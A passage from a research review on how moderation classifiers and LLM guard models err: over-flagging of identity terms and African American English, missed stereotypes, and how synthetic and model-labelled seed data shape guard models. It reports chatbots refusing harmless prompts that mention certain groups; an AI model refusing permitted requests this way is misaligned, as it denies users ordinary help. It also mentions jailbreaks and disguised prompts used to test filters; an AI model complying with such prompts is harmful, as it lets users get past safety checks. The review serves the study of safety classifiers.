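*Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited five commercial moderation services, from OpenAI, Jigsaw, Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and found that they both over-moderate and under-moderate text about social groups. Earlier audits of Perspective disagreed. One found that it systematically over-flagged LGBTQIA+ communities and people who argue against hate, while another found occasional over-flagging but no consistent bias against any group. Both could be right, since auditors use different test sentences and a service can change considerably between versions, as the Perspective comparison shows.

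Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open systems, ranging from a keyword list to two current multilingual guard models, in eleven languages. The test pairs harmful sentences with harmless ones that look similar. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system distinguished the two less well than an individual native speaker did. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters.

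Sabadin and colleagues argue that false alarms and missed harm both arise when a system judges a message by its words rather than by what it does. They cite the original HateCheck results, in which four classifiers were right about only 18% to 40% of harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs, such as "We fought hard for queer rights", but handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. They attribute this difference to training data, where harmless swearing is common but reclaimed slurs are not, the same imbalance that affected "gay". Their broader claim that the two kinds of error share a cause has less support, since only one of the five systems had both its worst over-flagging and its worst under-protection in the same language.

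They also found that an audit that reports only false positives can make a system look fairest in the language where it performs worst. A classifier that rarely flags anything in Arabic will produce few false positives there.

Chatbots decide whether to answer a request instead of scoring it, but they show similar patterns. In *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), the model Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) put 41 group names into 800 harmful requests and tested three models on them. On average, the models refused most often when the target was Mexican, Jewish or transgender, and less often when it was French, American or Taoist. All the requests were harmful, so the error here was to comply. These results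 show that changing a group's name can change a current model's decision, though they do not measure how a safety classifier learns.

### Stereotypes that contain no abuse

A classifier that relies on abusive words will also miss prejudice expressed without them. *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias* (Majumdar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines twelve English datasets into a benchmark of 46,781 texts, about 70% of them biased against some group. One biased text describes a Hispanic professor and adds that he came to the country illegally. Without examples in its prompt, Meta's guard model Llama Guard 3 missed 44% of the biased texts and wrongly flagged 18% of the unbiased texts.

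Its success depended heavily on the kind of bias. The F1 scores below are percentages. The prompt for the two Llama models included ten similar labelled examples. DeBERTa is a much smaller language model that Majumdar and colleagues trained on part of the benchmark.

| Dataset | Kind of text | Llama Guard 3 | Llama 3.1 70B | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | Hate and abuse | 90 | 92 | 91 |
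| ToxiGen | Machine-written hate | 84 | 82 | 83 |
| StereoSet | Stereotypes | 36 | 76 | 77 |
| BBQ | Stereotypes in short stories | 17 | 74 | 95 |
| BEC-Pro | Gender and occupation | 0 | 92 | 100 |

The guard model matched the others on these two hate datasets, but on two more, ImplicitHate and SBIC, it scored only 80 or 81 while both of the others scored at least 98. It failed almost completely on some kinds of stereotype. Some of these failures come from different definitions of harm. For example, the benchmark counts a sentence that shows a woman cooking as a gender stereotype, but few builders of a guard model would want to block it. The case for flagging is stronger for texts like the one about the Hispanic professor, which comes from StereoSet, where Llama Guard's F1 was only 36. DeBERTa's perfect score on BEC-Pro may be inflated, because its training data included sentences from the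 same dataset and it may have learned their recurring patterns.

### Seed data, pretraining and the written policy

Some of these errors may come from associations the language model learned from a huge amount of other text before it saw any labelled examples. Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi studied how gender bias in pretrained word embeddings affects a classifier that predicts occupations, in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (2019). They found that standard methods for removing the bias from the embeddings could make the classifier more biased, by giving it a clearer signal of gender. A classifier may therefore be biased even if its seed set is perfectly balanced.

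*Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of content moderators, reports that Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B flagged a harmless sentence about coming out to one's parents, while Gemma-2-9B did not. The two models that flagged it are general-purpose, so a seed set for moderation is an unlikely cause. Pretraining or general safety training could explain the mistake. A single example doesn't show how often this happens.

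A written policy can also produce false alarms or misses if it draws the boundary in the wrong place. But Llama Guard scored zero on BEC-Pro even though the prompt that Majumdar and colleagues used explicitly listed stereotypes about gender and professions as biased. Llama 3.1 70B did well with the same categories. Llama Guard had most likely learned a narrower definition of harm in training, and the new policy did not override it. Llama 3.1 70B's larger size may also have helped, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training examples.

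A builder could separate the three causes by scoring the same identity sentences with the untuned language model, then with versions trained on differently balanced seed sets, and finally under different written policies, changing one thing at a time. Dixon and colleagues tested the effect of training data, using a small network on Wikipedia comments. Outsiders usually can't do this for a commercial service, because they can test the finished classifier but can't retrain it.

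## Dialect as a false signal of harm

A classifier can flag a harmless message because of the dialect it is written in, even if the message names no group. The best-studied case is African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety that many Black Americans speak. Its grammar allows speakers to leave out "is", for example, as in "She at the library studying". In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) tested pairs of phrases on Jigsaw's classifier, Perspective. Perspective rated "I saw him yesterday" 6% toxic and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%, although AAE speakers understand both as harmless.

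### Tests on real tweets

To find out whether such errors come from training data, Sap and colleagues examined the Davidson and Founta datasets. Neither records the dialect of a tweet, so they estimated it with a model that Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues had built in 2016 from about 60 million tweets with known locations. That model uses census data to learn which words are typical of areas with many Black or many white residents, and gives any tweet a probability of being AAE. This probability correlated at 0.42 with the "offensive" label in the Davidson dataset and at 0.35 with the "abusive" label in the Founta dataset. Its correlation with Davidson's "hate speech" label was slightly negative, at −0.06.

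They then trained a neural network on each dataset and looked at its mistakes on held-out tweets. Among tweets without an "offensive" label, the network trained on the Davidson data classified 46.3% of those in AAE as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English, the variety that the dialect model associates with white Americans. For the "abusive" label in the Founta data, the rates were 26.0% and 4.5%. The opposite mistake was more common for white-aligned tweets. The Davidson-trained network classified 7.9% of the harmful ones as harmless, compared with 1.1% of the harmful AAE tweets.

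These rates are calculated as if the labels were correct. If labellers marked a harmless AAE tweet as offensive, a network's decision to flag it counts as correct, so the actual false positive rate may be higher than 46.3%.

Sap and colleagues also ran both networks on tweets from 4,132 people who had reported their race in a survey. The Davidson-trained network gave tweets by African American authors an average 20.0% probability of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for white authors. This gap is smaller than the gap between dialects, but it doesn't depend on a model's guess about dialect. Treating it as bias still requires assuming, as Sap and colleagues explicitly do, that the average tweet is equally toxic across dialects.

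*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) covered more datasets. The researchers trained a simple word-based classifier on each of five, including a smaller set by Waseem that activists had labelled and a harassment dataset by Jennifer Golbeck and colleagues. They used the same dialect model to pick out 1.1 million tweets by people who mostly wrote AAE and 14.5 million by people who mostly wrote white-aligned English. The table shows the share of each group's tweets that each classifier put in a harmful class.

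| Training data | Class | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem (activists) | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Davidson | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta | Hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| Founta | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

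The one clear exception was the racism label in the Waseem and Hovy data, which the classifier applied to 0.3% of white-aligned tweets and 0.1% of AAE tweets.

Nobody had labelled these millions of tweets for abuse, so part of the gap could reflect a real difference in content. To reduce that possibility, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber repeated the comparison on tweets that all contained the same word, a reclaimed form of a racial slur. The gap in harassment rates shrank to 8.5% against 7.8%. The classifiers trained on the Davidson and Founta data put almost every tweet with the word in a harmful class, for both groups. The groups differed only in which harmful class their tweets were put in. The Davidson-trained classifier labelled 64.5% of the white-aligned tweets "hate speech", compared with 57.8% of the AAE tweets.

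For those two classifiers, much of the original gap may therefore come from how often each group uses a few such words rather than from AAE grammar. To check whether any single word could explain their correlations, Sap and colleagues recalculated them without the tweets that contained it. Nearly all the correlations remained. The exception was "hateful" in the Founta data, where the correlation with AAE fell from 0.14 to 0.05 without two forms of the reclaimed slur. Removing one word at a time can't rule out that several words together produce most of the effect.

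### How the link gets into a seed set

Collecting tweets with a word list can over-represent African American English (AAE). In the tweets that Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber used, one reclaimed slur appears in 2.25% of AAE tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones. AAE tweets make up only 7% of the two groups combined, but they would make up 53% of the results of a search for that word. The Davidson dataset began with Hatebase, a crowdsourced list of hate terms, and the dataset over-represents AAE because some of the listed terms that AAE speakers use are among the most frequent on Twitter.

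Founta and colleagues boosted their random sample with tweets that contained a Hatebase term and expressed negative sentiment. Filtering by sentiment may add to the problem, because emotion classifiers also misclassify AAE. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), the false positive rate of one such classifier, SpanEmo, was 25% on text with few AAE features and 60% on text with many. The best-performing models in that audit falsely detected anger and disgust more often in AAE, and joy less often.

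A skewed search fills the dataset with AAE tweets that contain words many labellers find offensive. This can produce a correlation even if every label is right, so the correlation of 0.42 is not by itself evidence that labellers misjudged the tweets. Perspective's scores correlated with AAE at 0.31 in the Davidson data and 0.45 in the Founta data, but at only 0.06 in 100,000 random tweets from a general collection. The correlation may also be lower there because AAE is rarer in a random sample, but the difference fits with the two datasets containing an unrepresentative sample of AAE.

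Labellers also misread AAE. Sap and colleagues showed 1,351 tweets to three separate groups of crowdworkers and collected five judgements per tweet from each group. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its inferred dialect, and the third also read that the author was probably Black. Workers who saw only the tweet said 42.5% of the time that an AAE tweet could offend someone. This fell to 33.1% with the dialect and 30.1% with the likely race. When workers were asked whether the tweet offended them personally, only the information about race made a statistically significant difference.

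The extra instructions also stated that certain words, and the suffix "-ass", are harmless in AAE. Some workers may have followed that hint without understanding the tweets any better, and others may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Either way, the practical conclusion for someone building a classifier is that a paragraph of instructions changed the labels. About three quarters of the workers were white, and a panel with more AAE speakers might not have needed the paragraph. Sabadin and colleagues note that in Sap's 2022 study, labellers with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic. Expertise doesn't seem to be enough to prevent the problem, since the classifier trained on activists' labels flagged AAE tweets as sexist about twice as often as white-aligned ones.

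A seed set can also contain too few harmless AAE examples, even if every label is right. The network that Sap and colleagues trained on the Davidson data had an accuracy of 94.3% on AAE tweets, higher than its 87.5% on white-aligned tweets. It nevertheless wrongly flagged 46.3% of the AAE tweets without the "offensive" label. Both figures can hold only if such tweets were scarce. If q is their share of the AAE tweets, then:

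0.463 × q ≤ 1 − 0.943, so q ≤ 0.12

At least 88% of the AAE tweets in the test data must have carried the "offensive" label, compared with 77% of the whole dataset. With so few AAE tweets labelled otherwise, the network could do well by treating AAE itself as a sign of offence. A builder who compared accuracy by dialect would have concluded that the network worked better for AAE speakers.

These causes need different repairs, because relabelling of the kind Zhou tried can't supply harmless AAE tweets that the search never collected.

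### Image-prompt filters in five dialects

Tweets by different people differ in content as well as dialect. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) kept the content fixed by translating the same image-generator prompts into several dialects. They took 2,216 harmful prompts from an existing benchmark and used the language model GPT-5.4 to help write 2,400 harmless ones from photo captions. GPT-5.4 then translated all the prompts from standard American English into AAE and four other varieties, producing 23,080 dialect prompts.

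They tested three text filters. NSFW-T is an open-source classifier built on DistilBERT, a small language model. LatentGuard compares a prompt's embedding with those of listed harmful concepts. The third is OpenAI's moderation service.

| Variety of English | NSFW-T false positive rate | NSFW-T recall | LatentGuard false positive rate | LatentGuard recall | OpenAI recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
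| Standard American | 15.6% | 71.6% | 3.8% | 37.3% | 30.0% |
| AAE | 32.4% | 88.1% | 8.1% | 52.4% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 76.1% | 2.8% | 45.2% | 28.2% |
| Singaporean | 21.3% | 74.1% | 8.6% | 41.9% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 69.4% | 1.3% | 34.6% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 73.2% | 6.5% | 41.7% | 25.4% |

NSFW-T wrongly flagged 15.58% of harmless prompts in standard English and 32.37% in African American English (AAE), so AAE speakers would have about twice as many harmless requests blocked. OpenAI's service flagged at most 0.25% of the harmless prompts in any variety, but it missed about 70 more of the 2,216 harmful prompts in AAE than in standard English. Its recall also fell by 7.7 points when Kim and colleagues translated prompts from standard German into Bavarian, and by 2.5 points when they translated prompts from standard Arabic into Egyptian Arabic.

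The filters therefore err in different directions, and a single filter can treat dialects differently. NSFW-T flagged harmless Jamaican prompts half as often as standard ones. LatentGuard caught more of the harmful AAE prompts, which Kim and colleagues describe as "over-flagging" but which is an improvement in recall. The evidence against LatentGuard on AAE is that its false positive rate rose from 3.8% to 8.1%.

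OpenAI's recall is low in every variety partly because its taxonomy and the benchmark define harm differently. More than a third of the benchmark's "toxic" prompts concern logos, cartoon characters, political figures or political metaphors, which OpenAI's taxonomy doesn't treat as harms in themselves.

### Ruling out typos and mistranslation

A filter might react to dialect only because the spelling is unfamiliar. To test this, Kim and colleagues added random typos to each standard prompt until they had changed it as much as the dialect translation had. They measured the change with CLIP, a model that many image generators use to interpret prompts, by comparing the embeddings of the original and altered versions. They adjusted the number of typos until the two similarities nearly matched, repeated the procedure with five sets of random typos, and calculated:

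bias gap = change caused by dialect − change caused by matched typos

For harmless AAE prompts, typos raised NSFW-T's false positive rate by only 0.03 points, leaving a bias gap of 16.76 points, so unfamiliar spelling evidently wasn't the cause. Typos alone lowered OpenAI's recall on AAE by 1.16 points, more than a third of the 3.11-point drop. For Jamaican English, typos reproduced more than half of the drop. The evidence that OpenAI's service reacts to dialect in particular is therefore weaker than the evidence that NSFW-T does.

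The typo control is limited because it matches the size of the change as measured by CLIP, which may differ from the change in NSFW-T's own representation. Typos also don't change a prompt's tone, while the translations often made it more casual. One harmless prompt about a boy on a skateboard gained the words "doing a sick jump trick and stuff", and its NSFW-T score rose from 0.05 to 0.92. Many people who don't speak AAE write like that. Testing a version in casual standard English would show how much of the effect comes from informality.

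Kim and colleagues checked the translations for changes in meaning by having a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, translate the dialect prompts back into standard English. An automated evaluator rated 98.5% of the results as having the same content as the originals. But translating back can restore neutral wording and so hide a change of tone. In one prompt about a thief, the AAE version replaced "moves" with "creep" and "taking" with "snatchin'", which makes the scene sound more sinister. No native speakers judged whether the dialect prompts sounded natural.

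### Retraining a filter with a few dialect prompts

Kim and colleagues also tested whether including dialect examples in the training data would close the gap. They trained DistilBERT on 90% of the prompts and tested it on the rest, keeping all versions of a prompt on the same side of the split. They varied the share of training examples in dialect while keeping the total at about 4,150. The gap below is the average absolute difference between each dialect's false positive rate and that of standard English, over ten training runs. The counts of dialect prompts are approximate.

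| Share in standard English | Dialect prompts | Mean gap, in points | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 11.47 | 7.35 |
| 99.5% | 21 | 5.24 | 6.80 |
| 99.0% | 42 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 97.5% | 104 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Equal shares of six varieties | 3,460 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

About 42 examples, or roughly eight per dialect, almost eliminated the gap. Because the model and the amount of data stayed the same, this is direct evidence that a lack of dialect examples can cause false alarms. Builders could collect this many examples in an afternoon.

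However, the task was unusually easy. The harmless prompts were photo captions that GPT-5.4 had expanded with strings of photographic terms, such as "35mm lens" and "8k", while the harmful prompts came from another source and often read like ordinary sentences. A classifier could tell them apart by style without learning much about harm, and with balanced data its accuracy was 99.95% even on its worst group. Dialect may have caused false alarms by making the harmless prompts look less like strings of keywords, and a few examples could correct that. This would also explain why recall hardly changed at any ratio. Harmless and harmful tweets share much more vocabulary and style, so a moderation classifier would probably need many more examples.

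The dialect prompts also took their labels from the standard versions, so the experiment did not include errors by labellers who misread AAE. GPT-5.4 produced both the training and test translations. A classifier that has adapted to GPT-5.4's version of AAE may not do as well on messages from people who speak the dialect.

At 99.5%, the standard deviation of the gap is larger than its mean, because some training runs produced a large gap and others hardly any. Kim and colleagues drew equal numbers of examples from each combination of dialect and label during training, which lowered the mean gap from 5.24 to 3.00 points. Adding a method that concentrates on the worst-performing group lowered it only slightly further, to 2.93. They conclude that balanced sampling accounts for most of the improvement, but with ten runs and so much spread, even the drop to 3.00 could be chance.

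### Audits of newer models

Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, used real tweets to audit toxic-bert, a widely used classifier trained on Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments. The classifier gave 10,000 AAE tweets an average toxicity score of 0.279, compared with 0.148 for 10,000 standard ones. Ghimire inferred dialect with the Blodgett model and treated every tweet as harmless, so the comparison has the same weakness as the 2019 studies. It also lacks their tests with a fixed word or self-reported race.

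To test language models that judge toxicity, *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (2024) proposes rewriting human-labelled statements in several dialects and separately measuring a model's agreement with people, its stability across languages and its stability across dialects. Stability alone could be misleading, because a model that misses the same harmful statement in every dialect is still stable.

Chatbots can also become more permissive when people write in dialect. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, to continue sentences on race, gender, religion and politics. The models refused more often when the user said he was Black, and almost never when the instruction was in AAE. But the study used the same invented AAE instruction, beginning "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", for every request. The models may have been reacting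 to that wording, which includes a garbled phrase that no speaker would write.

Some of the difference in how a classifier handles dialects exists before a builder adds any seed examples. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) tested nine language models that had not yet had instruction training on matched texts in AAE and standard English. All nine predicted the AAE texts less accurately. Loss averaged 0.56 higher on AAE, which means that the models gave each word or word fragment about 1.75 times more probability in standard English. A classifier built on such a model starts out worse at predicting AAE, although this doesn't determine whether it will flag too much or too little.

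Reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human judges, give the most mixed results. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 of them on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. All 17 chose the better answer less often after rule-based software had translated the prompts and answers into AAE, by four percentage points on average. One model correctly preferred a refusal to an answer that revealed a partner's iPhone PIN, but reversed its preference when the question became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

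All 17 reward models also gave higher scores to standard English than to machine-translated AAE. When Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs in which people wrote both versions, only six models preferred standard English, while nine preferred AAE and two had no clear preference. The apparent bias in the machine-translated test may therefore be partly a reaction to unnatural text. AAE-speaking students rated the output of one of the two translation tools only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. However, the human-written pairs were mostly tweets, and the reward models had to score them without a prompt, which they don't normally do.

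Yang found much smaller effects in ten reward models, which tended to favour standard English on algorithm problems and AAE on logic and planning. Yang changed the dialect of only the questions, whereas Mire and colleagues changed the dialect of the answers being scored. Mire and colleagues suggest asking AAE speakers to write pairs of prompts and answers in both varieties, which would avoid the unnatural translations and the missing prompts.

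## Seed examples written by language models and classifiers guided by a written policy

Comments and tweets make a poor seed set for a guard model, which has to recognise dangerous requests that insult nobody and also judge the chatbot's answers. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Meta's first guard model, points out that social media datasets mostly cover hate speech and contain no pairs of prompts and answers. Builders needed different examples, and by then language models could write and label them.

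### Where guard models get their prompts and labels

Meta started with conversations, released by Anthropic, in which people had tried to get harmful answers from a chatbot. Inan and colleagues kept only the first prompt of each conversation, had a Llama model write new answers, and had Meta's in-house red team (specialists in attacking AI systems) label the prompts and answers. Of the 13,997 prompts, 3,915 involved criminal planning and only 89 involved self-harm. They set aside a quarter of the data for testing, which left about 67 self-harm prompts for training and 22 for testing.

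Conversations from Anthropic also went into several later guard models. Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) added 14,000 of these examples to 120,000 synthetic ones. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) mixed some into a dataset written mostly by GPT-4. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) used them for NVIDIA's dataset, and *Granite Guardian* (2024) describes a first round of labelling based on them. These classifiers are less independent than they look because they share part of their seed material, and they may share some of its gaps. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a much larger dataset, written and labelled mainly by language models.

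| Guard model | Source of prompts | Source of labels | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Anthropic's conversations | Meta's red team | 13,997 |
| ShieldGemma | Mostly language models | Three people per example | 15,000 |
| WildGuard | Mostly GPT-4 | Mostly GPT-4 | 86,759 |
| Aegis 2.0 | Anthropic's conversations and three sets of risky prompts | People, plus three language models for answers | 34,248 |
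| Qwen3Guard | Mostly language models | Mostly votes among Qwen models | 1.19 million |

One classifier's labels can also influence another's training data. Rao and colleagues used OpenAI's moderation service to label 1,888 prompts from real users. That service had an F1 of only 12.1% on their own human-labelled test prompts, so some of the 944 user prompts it labelled harmless may well be harmful by WildGuard's definition. Ghosh and colleagues needed separate labels for answers because their annotators had judged whole conversations. They had three language models vote on these labels, and chose the combination of models and instructions that agreed best with WildGuard. WildGuard had been trained on GPT-4's labels, so those labels indirectly influenced NVIDIA's dataset.

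The origin of a label can become unclear when datasets are reused. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a classifier trained on WildGuard's data and calls the labels "human-annotated", although GPT-4 assigned most of them and people checked a sample of 500. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) pools more than 55 public datasets and maps their labels onto one taxonomy. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) keeps its sources' labels without having several people relabel the text, so it has no figure for agreement between labellers across its 464,092 training rows.

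### From a taxonomy to a synthetic seed set

Google's account of ShieldGemma is detailed enough to follow step by step:

1. The team chose four kinds of harm: hate, harassment, dangerous content and sexual content. A language model listed topics for them, and uses of a chatbot such as writing an email.
2. The team combined these ingredients in prompt templates. One combination was hate speech, chefs, stereotypes, a report and the UK.
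3. A language model wrote a prompt for each combination. For the one above, it asked for a report on how hot-headed and bossy head chefs are. This step produced 50,000 prompts and another 50,000 prompts with answers.
4. A critic model read batches of examples and suggested how to make new ones more varied or more difficult. The generator followed its suggestions and wrote 20,000 more.
5. The team added Anthropic's 14,000 examples, grouped everything by similarity and kept 15,000, mostly ones about which an earlier Google model was unsure.
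6. Three people labelled each example, and the majority decided.
7. For extra training examples, a model swapped identity terms, for instance one nationality for another. People removed bad results, and the rest kept their original labels.

The formula for keyword search needs some changes to describe this process. Let t(c) be how often the template uses a combination of ingredients c, g(x | c) the probability that the generator then writes x, and k(x) the probability that x survives filtering. The share of x in the seed set is:

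q(x) = k(x) × [sum over c of t(c) × g(x | c)] ÷ (the same expression summed over all x)

The share of x in real text, p(x), no longer appears. This is the main appeal of synthetic data, because a builder can produce ten thousand examples of a harm that users rarely mention. It also means that nothing keeps the examples close to what users write unless the builder adds a constraint through the template, generator or filter.

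The taxonomy limits which examples can be generated from the template. ShieldGemma defines six harms, but Google generated prompts for only four. The 4,500 test examples include 895 labelled as hate, 70 as violence and 40 as obscenity, and Google did not report performance on violence or obscenity.

Chatbots with safety training usually refuse to write the worst material, which limits the examples they can generate. The Qwen team used base models, which lack that training, to write unsafe answers. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (2024) describes using jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, on Meta's own models. *Baszta* (2026), on a Polish classifier, reports generating prompts through Microsoft's Azure service with its standard safety filter on. The filter may have removed some of the more extreme examples.

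These workarounds can introduce false signals. In NVIDIA's dataset, Mistral-7B wrote most of the answers, but Gemma-2-27B wrote 5,200 refusals, which count as safe, so a classifier could learn to associate Gemma's style with safety. When Ghosh and colleagues removed these refusals, F1 on answers rose from 0.757 to 0.771 on one outside test and fell from 0.883 to 0.847 on another. Whether the refusals help therefore seems to depend on the test.

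Grammar can become a false signal in the same way. Most of Baszta's training text consisted of statements, whereas the harmful prompts it was meant to catch were commands such as "Write how...". One version of the training data therefore included 1,294 synthetic commands, which made up 4.9% of the total. Without enough harmless commands, a classifier could learn to treat commands as a sign of harm.

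Builders try to prevent this with matched pairs. The Qwen team gives the example of "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", which teaches the classifier that "make" is harmless. But "bomb" still perfectly predicts harm unless the data also includes harmless questions about bombs, such as how a disposal team works. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's builders put prompts inside 84 standard pieces of surrounding text and used 78 of them with both harmful and harmless content. The other six appear with only one label, so the classifier could learn to judge those prompts by the surrounding text alone.

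A labelling model may repeat the generator's mistakes. *Libra* (2025) describes a Chinese guard model for which Qwen-2.5-32B wrote the harmful queries and helped label the answers. If Qwen does not recognise a kind of harm, it may fail to write examples of it and may also mislabel examples that another model produces.

Using several labelling models helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three models each mislabel 10% of examples. A majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time if their errors are independent (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³), but 10% of the time if they all make the same errors. The Qwen team combined votes from several versions of Qwen, which probably share many errors. The combined labels reached an F1 above 0.9 on a human-labelled validation set, which suggests they are accurate for the kinds of text in that set.

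Human checks can show where a labelling model is least reliable. In Rao and colleagues' sample, GPT-4 agreed with the annotators' majority on 92% of labels for prompts but only 82% for answers. People disagreed about answers too, so not all of the remaining 18% were GPT-4's mistakes.

### Experiments that vary the source of the data

Rao and colleagues removed one source of WildGuard's training data at a time and retrained the model. Below, a "direct" prompt is a plainly worded request, and an "adversarial" prompt is a disguised one. The figures are F1 scores for judging prompts, as percentages.

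| Training data | Average of five public tests | WildGuard's test, adversarial prompts | WildGuard's test, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 86.1 | 85.5 | 88.9 |
| Without synthetic adversarial prompts | 84.6 | 77.1 | 84.4 |
| Without synthetic direct prompts | 83.6 | 85.7 | 89.8 |
| Without real users' prompts | 83.9 | 84.6 | 88.7 |
| Without existing prompts written by annotators | 84.8 | 84.5 | 86.8 |

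Real users' prompts made up only 2.2% of WildGuard's training data, and removing them hardly changed the score on WildGuard's own test set. But removing them lowered F1 by 10.3 points on ToxicChat, a benchmark of real prompts to a chatbot, and this accounts for nearly all of the drop in the average across public benchmarks. WildGuard's test set could not reveal the problem because its prompts are synthetic and were produced in the same way as most of the training data. Anyone who trains a classifier mostly on synthetic data should therefore test it on real traffic, even if only a small labelled sample is available.

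The experiment shows that a small amount of real text can have a large effect. It removed sources but did not replace GPT-4 with another generator, so it does not show how much of WildGuard's behaviour comes from patterns specific to GPT-4's output.

A similar caution applies to WildGuard's low rate of false alarms. As a filter for a chatbot, it reduced the success rate of disguised harmful requests from 79.8% to 2.4%, while refusals of disguised harmless requests rose from 0% to 0.4%. With the stricter of NVIDIA's two earlier Aegis models as the filter, the chatbot refused 16.0% of the disguised harmless requests. But the test included only 250 disguised harmless requests, so 0.4% is a single refusal. The same method also produced both the test prompts and WildGuard's adversarial training prompts.

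When Ghosh and colleagues trained on the annotators' verdicts for whole conversations, F1 on answers in WildGuard's test was 0.51, compared with at least 0.75 when they trained on the three models' labels. The human labels did badly mainly because the annotators had judged the whole conversation, which counts as unsafe when a chatbot refuses a harmful request, even though the answer is safe. This is a good reason to use the models' labels, but not evidence that models judge harm better than people. The comparison also somewhat favours the models, because Ghosh and colleagues had selected them for agreement with WildGuard.

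The proportion of safe examples also shifts the boundary between what a classifier passes and what it flags. The Qwen team found that doubling the number of safe examples from an even split, without changing the policy or any labels, made the classifier pass some borderline prompts it had previously flagged.

### Generating examples from written rules

Builders can also start from a written policy. In 2025 Anthropic described Constitutional Classifiers, which learn from examples that a language model generates from a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) applies the same idea to an open model. Its pipeline turns each subcategory of the rules into matching harmful and harmless prompts and then varies their form. Of its 1.26 million examples, 35.0% are harmful, 47.9% are harmless but close to a boundary in the rules, and 17.2% are ordinary harmless requests.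 Many older datasets lack difficult harmless examples like those in the second group. But someone still has to write the rules, and if they omit a harm, the pipeline has no category from which to generate examples of it.

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the method to build a test. GPT-4o extracted more than 1,000 rules from over 150 policy documents, such as platform rules and the EU's data protection law, GDPR. Models without safety restrictions wrote prompts that broke each rule, and the researchers then produced harmless prompts on the same subjects. The table shows the recall of six guard models, in percent.

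| Guard model | Social media messaging | GDPR | Finance | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | 22.9 | 9.8 | 13.5 | 46.7 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 36.3 | 60.2 | 82.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 49.4 | 24.5 | 49.0 | 69.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 54.8 | 3.4 | 60.6 | 75.9 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 29.6 | 4.6 | 1.0 | 51.9 |
| WildGuard | 85.1 | 90.2 | 77.1 | 86.2 |

ShieldGemma's 1.0% on finance is unsurprising because none of its harm categories covers offences such as insider trading. The Llama Guard results show that a newer version can be much worse at detecting a particular kind of harm. WildGuard scored 90.2% on GDPR, but its F1 there was only 66.4%, which implies that almost half of the prompts it flagged were harmless. These prompts are also synthetic, so the rates on real requests could differ considerably.

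### Whether a written policy replaces the seed set

OpenAI recommends models that take a written policy as input, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, to developers who have too few examples to train a good classifier for each risk. These models may still depend on examples.

Written policies often include examples. Inan and colleagues tested Llama Guard on OpenAI's 2022 dataset, where it had an AUPRC of 0.837 with Meta's categories and 0.847 with OpenAI's. Adding descriptions and two to four examples for each of OpenAI's categories raised the score to 0.872, compared with 0.856 for OpenAI's own service. With eight categories, that is 16 to 32 examples, in effect a very small seed set. Inan and colleagues do not report how the score changes with different examples, so it is unclear how much the choice matters.

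Earlier training may also override the policy. During Llama Guard's training, Meta sometimes deleted the category that an example violated and changed the label to "safe", to teach the model to apply only the categories it was given. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) used the same idea as a test. It took conversations that broke a rule in the supplied policy, removed only that rule and asked for a new verdict. A model that follows the policy should then answer "safe". DynaGuard-8B, which *DynaGuard* (2025) presents as a guard for policies written by users, switched to "safe" only 36% of the time. Qwen3-4B, a general model, did so 64% of the time, or 82% when it reasoned first.

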